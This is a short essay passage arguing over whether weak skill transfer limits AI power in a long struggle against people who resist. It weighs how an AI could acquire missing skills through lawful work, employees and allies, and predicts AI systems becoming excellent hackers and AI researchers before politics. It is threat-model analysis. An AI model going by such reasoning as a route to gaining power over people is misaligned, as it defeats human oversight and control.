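Weak transfer would not by itself limit AI power. A sceptic would also have to show that a system could not learn the missing skills through lawful work, get them from employees and allies, or win without them. These claims may be true, but studies of memory exercises and chess lessons are no evidence for them.

Weak transfer would still support a narrower claim, that a model's scores in mathematics and programming overstate how well it would do in a long struggle against people who resist. Developers could soon train many of the separate skills such a struggle requires, but political judgement would take longer because practice at it is slow and hard to score. We should then expect AI systems to become excellent hackers and AI researchers before they become good at politics.

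That order gives people some time to prepare, but perhaps not much, since AI research is the skill most likely to shorten the delay. The delay also depends on what work people give AI. If AI systems spend years running companies and election campaigns, they will get much of the practice that sceptics think they can't get.
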